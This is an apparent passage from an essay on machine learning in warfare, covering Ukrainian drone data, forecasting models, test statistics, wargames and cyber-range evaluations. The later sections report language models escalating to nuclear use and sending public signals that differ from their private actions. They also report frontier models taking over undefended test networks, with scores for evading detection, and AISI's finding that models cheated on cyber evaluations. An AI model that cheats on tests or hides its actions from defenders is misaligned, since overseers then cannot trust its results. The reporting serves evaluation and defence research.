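To repair a learned system, someone has to notice that it is failing, collect examples of what defeats it, label them, retrain the model, test it and install it on the equipment. Ukraine has put much of its effort into the middle steps.

OCHI, a non-profit system set up in 2022, showed commanders the video from all nearby drone crews on one screen. Its operators had not planned to archive the video, but then realised it was worth keeping. By December 2024 they had two million hours of it, from more than 15,000 crews, and were adding five or six terabytes a day, according to Newstream's *Ukrajinci vytrénují umělou inteligenci válečnými daty*, which relays a Reuters report. The defence ministry has a similar system called Avengers.

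On 10 August 2026 the ministry gave developers of Ukrainian defence AI access to five million battlefield images, according to UNN's *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*. In September the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs, a platform where British companies can now also train models on labelled footage from the war. In the Brave1 Dataroom, which the ministry built with the American company Palantir, developers work on models that detect and intercept Russian drones, according to DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* (2026).

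How much of this material is still useful depends on what a model has to recognise. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told Reuters that models learn to recognise targets by shape and colour. A tank's outline changes slowly, even if its crew paints the tank or covers it with netting, so footage from 2022 can still help. Old recordings are much less useful for a model that has to recognise a drone's radio signal or usual route.

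Ukraine would have a great deal of data even if only the last six weeks counted. If OCHI's two million hours had come in evenly over about three years, those weeks would account for nearly 80,000 hours. The defender with 100 labelled malware files a month had to add older data to get a usable sample, but a Ukrainian developer usually doesn't have to if someone has labelled the new footage. AI may also shorten the labelling. According to a headline on UNN's site, the ministry says AI saves up to 90% of the time people spend searching photos and videos for enemy targets.

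Data do not help with every step. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* attributes much of the country's speed to its organisation. Companies and volunteers respond directly to requests from the front, and the government refused to regulate military AI, so developers could put new applications into combat immediately. Some of the time saved would otherwise have gone into testing.

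The Russians appear to be slower at sharing data. Analysts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* say that Russia has a patchwork of systems, mostly for higher commanders, and that its dependence on Western servers made it hard to save footage from every drone. But an army with less data can still adapt quickly if it copies what works and trains its crews well, and Russia has also reorganised. Russia's Rubicon centre procures new drone technology, trains operators and has reportedly played a significant part in attacks on Ukrainian supply lines, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025).

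Wider access to the training data also carries a risk. The attackers in the KataGo experiments needed a copy of the program they were trying to beat. An enemy with the training data could build a fairly good imitation of a Ukrainian recogniser and test its decoys against that. This is presumably one reason the ministry keeps the data in secure environments.

### Hit rates without a comparison

In October 2024, Kyiv Post's *Artificial Intelligence Raises Ukrainian Drone Kill Rates to 80%* relayed reports that Ukrainian drones had hit their targets less than 50% of the time in 2023 and nearly 80% in 2024, and that AI software was largely responsible. The figures are second-hand and now two years old. More seriously, the drones, pilots, targets and jamming all changed between those years, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

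According to the same article, new pilots hit as little as 10% of the time, while the most experienced struggled to reach 50%. If an army gave its first AI drones only to experienced crews and compared them with new crews, the crews with AI could hit 50% of the time and the others 10%, even if the software did nothing. Armies have good reasons to give scarce equipment to their best crews, so observers are likely to mistake the crews' skill for an effect of the software. Assigning the software at random among similar crews would avoid this error, but a commander under attack may be unwilling to do that, and none of these reports describes such a comparison.

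People also disagree about much simpler quantities. Western analysts estimate that destroying a tank takes up to 100 small attack drones. When Janes, a publisher of defence information, put this estimate to one speaker, he replied that the real number was up to ten. Both figures may be right for different months or different ways of counting. An estimate of what AI adds is not very useful if the starting point is uncertain by a factor of ten.

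Nearly everyone who publishes such figures stands to gain from them. The ministry wants foreign partners, manufacturers want orders, and units want equipment and recruits. In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment announced that a ground vehicle had driven itself along 93% of a 20-kilometre supply route, with an operator taking over for the remaining 1.4 kilometres. This shows that such a trip is possible, but because a regiment can choose which trips to announce, we can't infer from it how often vehicles fail.

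Secrecy makes it hard to correct for any of this. An army that published its detector's error rates would help the enemy choose which drones to send. Molloy's interviews give a more careful picture than the press releases because she spoke to people with different jobs and promised them anonymity. But she could only use publishable information, and she warns readers not to treat her findings as definitive. Soldiers can also report reliably that jamming got worse in a certain month without knowing how they would have fared with different equipment.

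For these reasons, field reports are much better evidence that a countermeasure appeared than of how much difference it made. Several independent sources describe fibre-optic drones as an answer to jamming, and the cables are plainly visible, but nothing comparable supports the 80% hit rate.

### Forecasting tomorrow's drones

Besides recognising drones that have already arrived, Ukraine has tried to forecast where they will come, partly because it has far fewer gun crews, jammers and interceptor drones than it would need to cover the whole front. Even *Две модели против России* (2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru, points out this shortage. If the defenders knew where the next wave would come, they could move their crews there in time.

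Model 13 is meant to give commanders a forecast of strikes and reconnaissance flights for the following day. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which develops new methods for the alliance, built it with the Ukrainian armed forces and the support of JATEC, a joint NATO-Ukraine centre in Poland. They presented it in Vilnius on 13 October 2026. Its inputs include past Russian drone activity (which types of drone were used, when and how), weather, terrain and distance from the front line. The model divides a zone from 5 to 50 kilometres from the line of contact into map cells. For each cell, it estimates the intensity of strikes and reconnaissance flights, the level of threat, whether the threat is rising or falling, and a range of possible values. A JATEC representative gave these details to Business Insider, and Prime's *ИИ-оракул для ВСУ* (2026) relayed them.

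Reports differ on how far the model is in use. In mid-October the defence ministry said that the developers had checked it on real data and that it was ready to be integrated into the army's systems, according to LB.ua's *Україна та НАТО розробили ШІ-моделі для прогнозу атак БпЛА* (2026). Two weeks later Antena 3's *Ce este „Modelul 13”, sistemul AI dezvoltat de NATO* reported that troops at the front had begun to use it. In December Ukraina.ru still described its connection to DELTA, the Ukrainian army's digital map and command system, as a future step. The first users may have it as a tool separate from DELTA.

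Nobody has published the model's accuracy. The ministry says only that it predicts with "high probability". Kommersant's *Атаки российских дронов на Украину спрогнозируют с помощью ИИ* noted that the ministry had also not disclosed the period the data cover or any results from combat. The ministry's claim means little without a comparison to a forecast that tomorrow will be like today, which may be as hard to beat for map cells as it is for countries at war. The range of possible values is easier to check. If the model's ranges should contain the true number nine times in ten, anyone with the records can count how often they do.

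### How steady Russian habits are

A model of past activity works best if the activity follows lasting patterns. Published data on this mostly concern long-range drones aimed at cities, which Model 13 does not cover, but they give an idea of how fast Russian practice can change. According to the news agency AFP's tally of the Ukrainian air force's daily reports, Russia launched about 5,400 long-range drones in June 2025 and 6,300 in July. The number fell to about 4,100 in August, when another rise of 16% would have brought it to 7,300, and then rose to 5,600 in September. The fall could have had several causes, such as stockpiling for later attacks or the August talks between the American and Russian presidents. Neither would have appeared in records of earlier launches and the weather.

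Over longer periods the trend was clearly upward. Razusova, in *UAV Saturation and Air Defense Adaptation*, found rapid growth in the number of Shahed drones and signs that large attacks partly overwhelmed the defences. In January 2026, LB.ua's *Ukraine’s air defence and the state of the sky* extended the 2025 trends into 2026 using what it called secondary-school mathematics. It projected 200 to 300 drones a night and 600 to 900 in massive strikes, and stated that this would happen only if the trends continued.

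Such a forecast is hard to check. In September 2026 the defence ministry said that its forces had neutralised more than 350,000 Russian drones since the start of the year, including at least 220,000 fixed-wing drones, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania y la OTAN buscan herramientas de IA para predecir la actividad* (2026). That is more than 800 fixed-wing drones a day, but it does not refute a forecast of 300 a night, because the count evidently includes many smaller drones near the front.

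In the zone that Model 13 does cover, the main change reported for 2025 was that Rubicon's crews began targeting the roads and vehicles that supply the front. A model trained on earlier records would have learned where drones looked for trenches and guns, but could have learned about the supply roads only from the first attacks on them. With fresh data every day this could happen quickly, but a forecast would have been most useful for those first attacks.

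### What a response would do to the forecast

The ministry's check on real data used flights from before the model was in use, so it cannot show how the Russians will respond to the model. If they take a week to notice that the defenders are moving guns to the cells with the highest forecasts, the guns will shoot down more drones during that week. If they notice overnight and send the drones elsewhere, the forecast will look badly wrong, even though the defenders protected those cells for a night. Whether daily retraining can keep up depends on how strongly and how fast the Russians respond, as it does in the theory of retraining.

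Some of what the model learns should hold however the opponent responds. Small drones fly badly in fog, strong wind and icing conditions no matter who is guarding the cell, and short-range drones can't reach the far end of the zone. A forecast based on weather and distance is more robust than one based on a crew's habit of using the same valley, though the defenders would probably most like to know the crews' habits.

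The Russians also know a good deal about the model. Prime, a Russian state news agency, published the model's inputs, zone and outputs on 29 October. The most important input is the record of past Russian flights, which the Russians know better than the Ukrainians do, and they can look up the weather and the terrain. They could therefore build a rough copy and send their drones wherever it predicts few. If the defenders always followed the map, the Russians could work out where the guns were missing. The defenders can protect themselves by sometimes departing from the map at random, like the patrol at the two depots, but they then make less use of the forecast's accuracy.

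A different problem can arise even if the Russians never respond. Suppose that 100 drones a day fly over each of two cells, and that the defenders notice 80 in the cell that has gun crews and 50 in the one that has none. The records show more drones in the cell with the crews. Defenders who rely on a model trained on those records will send the crews back there, and the next day's records will seem to confirm the forecast. The forecast will keep looking right until someone compares it with an independent count, such as one from radar that covers both cells equally.

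A related model, also due to become part of DELTA, analyses the movements of Russian forces, and NATO has made publicity part of its purpose. *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) describes the model as a "cognitive signal" to the Russians that others can monitor and understand them from far away. Its creator, Talia Beech, first built it to study endangered birds, and says that the science stayed the same while the context changed. The mathematics of how groups spread over a landscape may well carry over. But unlike birds, Russian commanders can read about the model, and the announcement gives them a reason to try to defeat it by changing their routes. If they respond by moving less or hiding more, that could suit Ukraine even though it makes the model less accurate.

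Model 32, which JATEC presented together with Model 13, is less exposed to this problem. It plans artillery missions by discarding the options that logistics, ballistics or range rule out, and then ranking the rest. A gun's range and the number of shells in its depot do not depend on what the enemy expects. Model 32 was still a prototype in October.

### A quiet border

An opponent can also deliberately create a pattern, long before any model exists, and then break it once. A clear recent example is the attack of 7 October 2023, when several thousand people from Gaza, led by the armed group Hamas, broke through the border into Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

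The Israeli army's summaries of its own inquiries, published in February 2025, describe a settled belief that Hamas was mainly interested in governing Gaza and did not want a large war. Hamas's behaviour had fitted this belief, as it had stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. According to the inquiries, Hamas was meanwhile preparing the attack and deceiving Israel about its intentions. The army had prepared for a much smaller raid at a few points along the border.

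On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. The same thing had happened before without an attack. Officers discussed this and other signs that night but did not put the border on full alert.

Suppose such a sign had appeared five times, each time without an attack. A simple learner that starts by treating all attack probabilities as equally likely and then counts cases would put the chance of an attack on the sixth occasion at one in seven, and after 20 quiet occasions at one in 22. These estimates are sensible if each occasion is an independent draw from the same process. If the enemy is rehearsing, the defenders cannot learn from the count which occasion will be the real attack, and the enemy can lower the defenders' estimate further by rehearsing again.

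People made the mistaken forecast, and the published summaries do not attribute the failure to a learned system. The border defences relied heavily on technology, including cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns, and the attackers disabled many of these with small drones at the start. This blinded the defenders without the attackers having to mislead any model. The attack is therefore poor evidence about how machine learning performs, though a system trained only on the record of incidents at the fence would probably have reached the same conclusion as the officers.

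Israeli intelligence had better evidence in a Hamas plan for a mass assault on the border, which it had obtained more than a year before the attack. Its analysts had judged the plan to be beyond the group's abilities. The plan was a single document, and statistics on past raids could not have shown how seriously to take it. The army also investigated itself, and in November 2025 a panel of former senior officers found some of its inquiries inadequate.

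The army could have responded differently to the SIM cards without a better forecast. Even at odds of one in 22, the losses that a few more companies of soldiers at the fence might have prevented were large enough to justify sending them. But an army that sent them every time would have recorded only false alarms until 7 October, and a system scored on its rate of false alarms would have learned to stop sending them.

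## Trials, wargames and what a test score can certify

An army needs to know whether a detector or an autopilot works before a war starts, so it runs trials. The result is usually a count, such as 300 trials without a failure. How well that count predicts performance in war depends largely on whether anyone in the trials was trying to make the system fail.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

A system that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. A tester who has seen 300 clean trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial ends in failure, the tester needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

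This limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. Suppose a low sun behind an approaching drone always blinds a camera, and this happens once in 1,000 trials. The chance that 300 trials all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The tester's claim would still be correct, since the overall failure rate is only 0.1%. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can choose to attack only when the sun is low and behind the drone, and the camera will then fail every time. KataGo had the same problem with opponents who could produce a ring in every game.

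More trials help to some extent. In 3,000 trials there is a 95% chance that at least one will have a low sun, and the engineers can then look for the cause of the failure. But some conditions occur only when an enemy creates them, and ordinary trials will not include those, however many are run.

Trials also provide less evidence when they share an opponent. Suppose ten pilots fly 30 sorties each against an air-defence system, and each pilot either knows how to beat it or doesn't. The 300 sorties are then equivalent to ten independent trials. If none of the ten pilots beats the system, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of pilots could. An enemy would also send its best pilots rather than a random sample.

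A failure is easier to interpret than a success, because a single failure shows that a weakness exists. Testers with little time can therefore learn more from a few people trying to win than from hundreds of routine runs.

### Five bouts in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between programs that fly simulated F-16 fighters. Programs from eight teams first flew against five from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Host, in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, won the contest. Its program then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

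If the five bouts were independent, the program's chance of beating this pilot, Banger, was above about 55%, with 95% confidence. It was probably much higher, because Banger never got a shot on target.

The human pilot had five bouts to find a weakness in the program. In the last one he tried a new tactic, turning hard to put distance between the two aircraft, but Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that this only delayed his defeat. An attacker with a copy of the program, like the attacker that beat KataGo, could have kept looking for weeks.

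The program could not adapt either, since the rules did not allow learning during the tournament. The rules also limited both sides to nose guns, as *AI Versus Ace* explains, so Heron's program never had to face missiles or an enemy who refused to come close. *AI Versus Ace* puts the program's training at 4 billion dogfights, equal to about 12 years of combat experience. These figures are inconsistent, because 12 years contain fewer than 400 million seconds. Four billion simulator steps, at about ten steps a second, would fit the 12-year figure.

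The simulator gave the program perfect information, which no pilot has in combat. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said that the program might have been exploiting a quirk of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). The program also flew straight at its opponent in a way that training rules forbid. A pilot who has obeyed those rules for years may be slow to respond to such an attack, at least in his first five bouts.

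DARPA and the Air Force then moved such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. In 2023 it flew practice dogfights over California against an F-16 with a human pilot, with safety pilots on board the X-62A ready to take over. Testing with real sensors in real air addresses part of Javorsek's worry. But DARPA did not publish who won, and both sides followed flight-safety rules that an enemy would ignore.

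The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights were not 21 trials of one system, and nobody could calculate a failure rate from them in the usual way. They are better evidence that a team can change a machine-learned pilot quickly and still fly it safely. That ability may matter more than a win over one pilot when the opponent keeps changing tactics.

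### Eight Marines and a robot

A much smaller trial shows what people can do when they know how a system learned. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers in DARPA's Squad X programme spent six days with a team of Marines, training a system to detect people. According to Business Insider, the Marines then made up a game in which they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

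All eight Marines succeeded. Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that two somersaulted for 300 metres and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, according to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). Another carried branches from a fir tree and walked behind them.

The Marines did not need the program's code because they had supplied much of its training and knew which movements it had seen. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that they took just a day to work out that they should not look like humans. The detector had apparently learned what walking people look like, and the engineers had no chance to retrain it during the game. By hiding in a box, the Marines deliberately created a covariate shift, because their appearance changed while the correct label was still "person".

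If the eight attempts had been independent, they would imply that the Marines' chance of success was above about 69%. They were not independent, since two of the Marines shared a box. But the exact rate hardly matters, because the engineers learned within a day about a weakness that six days of ordinary walking had not revealed.

The game was easier for the Marines than a real attack would have been. Nobody shot at them, and any sentry would have heard them giggling. Rolling for 300 metres towards a machine gun would have left them exposed to fire. The detector is also several years old, and current vision systems, which learn from far more varied pictures, might well notice a pair of boots under a box. But the Marines' method, looking for what the training had left out, is still relevant. If the engineers had added boxes and branches to the training data, the next team could have looked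 for something else that was missing.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Nobody can run a trial of a nuclear crisis the way Marines can test a robot by attacking it in a traffic circle, so governments have long used wargames with officials or officers as the players. Researchers have begun to replace these players with language models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

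The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one and disclosed the accident only to the side that had made the move.

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser moves to the same level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

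Claude never reached all-out war, but it appeared only 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. Zero all-out wars in 14 appearances is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The percentages for the other outcomes are just as rough.

GPT-5.2 changed most between scenarios. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, repeatedly threatening stronger action than it took. Gemini cited this record and predicted a large conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still failed to predict the strike.

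The models' forecasts were fairly good on average. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. Claude would have scored well on a test based on average error in those games, but it later misjudged GPT-5.2 badly under deadlines.

Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with its own scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them with fairly little effort.

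In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied almost 32,000 decisions by language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. Anyone who had used that result to certify a later OpenAI model as harmless would have been wrong about how it behaved in the games with deadlines.

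Earlier experiments were simpler. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. The models were more aggressive than the experts. They reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded but did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. The models in all of these studies, including Payne's, are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

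### What a simulated enemy can stand in for

Payne finds support in his games for several classic theories of nuclear strategy. This support is weak, because the models' training data almost certainly included the theories or a great deal of discussion of them. His prompts also used some of the theories' vocabulary, such as "escalation control". The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was partly repeating its instructions when it played that leader and called its unpredictability a tool.

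The models may also not have conceded partly because each of Payne's contests ended in victory for one side. But a real government can give up a province and survive. If planners tested a strategy only against these models, they would never see how it worked against an enemy who withdraws, rebuilds for two years and comes back.

Playing more games does not solve this problem. Three hundred games against copies of one model are closer to 300 games against one opponent than to one game against each of 300 opponents, because the copies share the same habits. Using models from several companies helps somewhat, though they are trained on much the same text.

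Still, simulated enemies can be useful in the way the Marines were. If one of them finds a move that defeats a plan, the planners can check whether a real enemy could make that move, without estimating how often it would happen. They can also change one condition at a time, which is impossible with past wars. Payne thinks such simulations help only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Experts in a wargame provide one check, but they are also only stand-ins for the enemy's leaders.

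If the enemy's leaders take advice from a language model, however, a simulation with the same model would reproduce part of the real decision, at least until the enemy updated the model or ignored its advice.

### A network with nobody on guard

In tests of AI hackers, the learning system is the attacker, and it matters whether anyone defends against it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On one called The Last Ones, a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May it had succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

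The test network in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had no defenders, and the testers point out that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. They therefore could not say whether it could attack a well-defended system.

An attacker's test score can depend heavily on the defenders. Suppose an attacker always completes all 32 steps if left alone, but defenders have a 5% chance of detecting and removing the attacker at each step. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. If the chance is 1% per step, the attack succeeds about 72% of the time.

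AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range had stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI published results for three OpenAI models in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

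The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the harder range. In July it had the best score on the easier one, The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Its lead there was a poor guide to its chances on the harder range.

The Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built their own tools. This is evidence against the view that a learned system can only repeat attacks it has seen, because the designers knew of no route through the network.

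But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's main limits. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to incidents. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and turned off one of Windows's protections for technical reasons. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords.

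Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

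Attacking and staying hidden are separate skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model's average success at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85%, but its evasion score was 52%, up from 51%. But a fast attacker has less need to hide. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a security team might stop the attack if it responds to an alarm within an hour, but be too late if it responds the next day.

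Active defenders can also change the network during an attack. They can disconnect a machine or replace a password the attacker has just stolen, so what the attacker has learned is no longer true. An undefended range stays the same throughout a run and resets before the next. These same conditions made Go so favourable to machine learning.

In April, AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends testing offensive AI in environments with active defenders. Even with active defenders, testers have to read the transcripts as well as the scores, because a model that cheats can get a high score without doing the task. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

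### What official rules require

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to work as intended in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. If a system's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, developers must test it again.

NATO's rules are more general. In the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, member states agreed that military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, and that they would test it within those uses throughout its life. They also agreed that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A revised strategy in 2024 called for shared testing facilities and methods. These principles do not specify how many trials to run or how hard the opponents should try.

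Rules of this kind need people to enforce them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half. A smaller office will have more trouble providing test opponents who have enough skill and time to find what the developers missed.

A requirement to face adaptive opponents also means little unless testers report who those opponents were. "No failures in 300 trials" would be more informative if it continued "against eight people who had watched the training and had one day to prepare". A buyer could then compare them with the enemy's engineers. Their failure after a day's preparation would show little about what a laboratory with a captured system could find in six months.

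Stated operating limits have a similar gap. A manufacturer can certify a detector for daylight, dry weather and distances up to 300 metres, and the Marines could still have evaded it while staying within those limits. They changed how they moved, which is hard to specify in advance. Limits still protect against fog and darkness, provided someone notices when the system is outside them and has another way to defend the position.

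Retesting after every change adds to the repair time, which can leave a system one countermeasure behind the opponent. An army could keep a standing set of quick tests that every new version must pass within days, and repeat the full trials only after larger changes. The quick tests would include every trick that beat an earlier version. This carries some risk because they cover only known tricks.

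Testing therefore has to continue after deployment. Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the government is also trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence.

Monitoring detects a change sooner when the system is used more often. Suppose a system normally fails 1% of the time, and its operators sound an alarm if it fails three or more times in 50 uses. About 1.4% of batches would then trigger a false alarm. If the enemy finds a countermeasure that raises the failure rate to 10%, the first full batch has an 89% chance of triggering the alarm. A drone detector with 50 targets a night would probably reveal the problem by morning. A missile interceptor that crews fire twice a month would take about two years to complete the batch, and a single failure in that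 time might let a missile destroy the headquarters.

### Judging the people and the machine together

All of these tests judge a system by how often it fails. Pfaff (2026), who directs strategic research at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that this is too narrow for the AI that armies now want to use in planning. He accepts reliability as a standard for a model that recognises enemy vehicles, because someone can check its answers and retrain it. But when a model proposes a plan or predicts what the enemy intends, there may be no right answer to check against. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

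He also warns that a more reliable model can make the model and its users less safe as a whole. Following John Zerilli and colleagues, he argues that people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases and alert officers catch nine errors out of ten, so that errors get through in 0.5% of cases. If a better model errs in only 1% of cases but its less attentive users catch one error in five, errors get through in 0.8% of cases, even though the model would score higher when tested alone.

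Pfaff would instead ask how well the people, models, data and procedures together fit their environment in three respects. Representational fit concerns whether the system picks up what matters and presents it in a form people can use. Inferential fit concerns whether it produces plausible explanations that help them act. Adaptive fit concerns whether feedback leads the staff to revise their picture of the situation, including their goals. Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle, watching for signs that the system's picture has begun to diverge from events.

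This works better against an adapting enemy than a certificate issued before the war. In a trial of the whole arrangement, testers could feed a headquarters false reports during an exercise and measure how long the staff take to notice and change their plan. They could then repeat the exercise without the AI to see what it adds.

Pfaff proposes no scale for fit and no threshold below which a commander should stop using a system. The people assessing fit may also share the system's mistakes. On the evening before 7 October, Israeli officers would probably have rated their picture of Hamas a good fit.

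The method also needs several cycles of decisions to work. Pfaff compares an army to a predator, which does not have to catch all the prey it chases, only enough to survive. The comparison holds when a mistake means missing one meal. An army that misjudges where the main attack will fall is like the prey, and it may not get another cycle to improve.

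## The argument that war cannot be learned from data

Better tests and faster retraining would not help much if war were something that no model can capture. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping recent argument of this kind in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which defends their earlier book against its critics. They write about artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, and do not discuss war. But if they are right that no machine can cope with open-ended situations, then no machine can command an army.

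### The argument step by step

Landgrebe and Smith begin by defining complex systems. The parts of such a system depend on each other, energy flows through it, its behaviour varies with context, and the set of states it can be in changes over time. A human being living in a society is one example. Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems behave non-ergodically, and that the data a model receives in a non-ergodic environment always differ in distribution from its training data. A low error in training and testing therefore guarantees nothing about later performance.

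They add that a computer can only execute models, and that nobody can produce an adequate model of a complex system, either by writing it down or by training a neural network. They conclude that no computer will ever do what human intelligence does, however fast it runs.

### Non-ergodic data and shifted data

The step from non-ergodicity to shifted data does not follow from their own definitions. They define ergodicity for a measure-preserving system, in which a step forward in time leaves the probability of every set of states A unchanged:

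μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A)

Here T moves the system one step forward and μ gives the probabilities. Any process such a system generates is stationary, whether or not it is ergodic. The bag with two coins, for example, is non-ergodic but stationary, because its probabilities never change.

A few lines later, Landgrebe and Smith loosen their definition, calling a process non-ergodic if its time average differs from its ensemble average or never settles. But George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in a measure-preserving system, the time average settles in practically every history. A process whose average never settles is therefore not stationary. The essay uses "non-ergodic" for both non-ergodicity and non-stationarity, but only non-stationarity leads directly to shifted data.

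Their everyday example has the same problem. They describe the molecules in a bottle of water at rest as ergodic, and say that heating or shaking the bottle makes them non-ergodic. Heating the bottle changes the probabilities, so "non-stationary" would be a better description.

Non-ergodicity does cause a shift in the data when a model learns from one history and is used in another. If a developer trains a model on tosses of the heads-heavy coin and the user draws a new coin from the bag, the model may do very badly. A model trained on one war and used in the next faces the same risk, but a model that is used in only one war and keeps learning from its data does not. When the data shift during a war, the enemy's countermeasures are usually enough to explain the change.

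Landgrebe and Smith write the shift as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, where D₀ is the training data and D₁ is the data the system meets in use. If these are sets of possible cases, the formula means that the system will meet at least one kind of case that its training could not have included. This often happens in war, as it did when drones guided by fibre-optic cable appeared. But a system can still work well when the formula holds, since a spam filter is hardly affected if one message in a million is of a new kind. A system can also fail when the formula does not hold, as KataGo did when it lost to rings of stones that the rules of Go had always allowed.

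### What a partial model can do

The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that a model will fail. A simple calculation shows that a two-kilowatt kettle needs about 170 seconds to heat a litre of water from 20 to 100°C if little heat escapes, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule in the water.

Landgrebe and Smith accept this kind of case. They acknowledge that partial models of complex systems exist and that computers can run them, as with language models, which capture mostly correct syntax. They call these models very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. But they claim that nobody can model the total behaviour of a complex system, such as everything a human brain can do.

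This concession weakens the argument considerably when it is applied to war. A network of microphones that detects drones needs a model of propeller noise, but no model of what the pilot thinks about the war. The patrol at the two depots could limit its expected loss without any model of the enemy.

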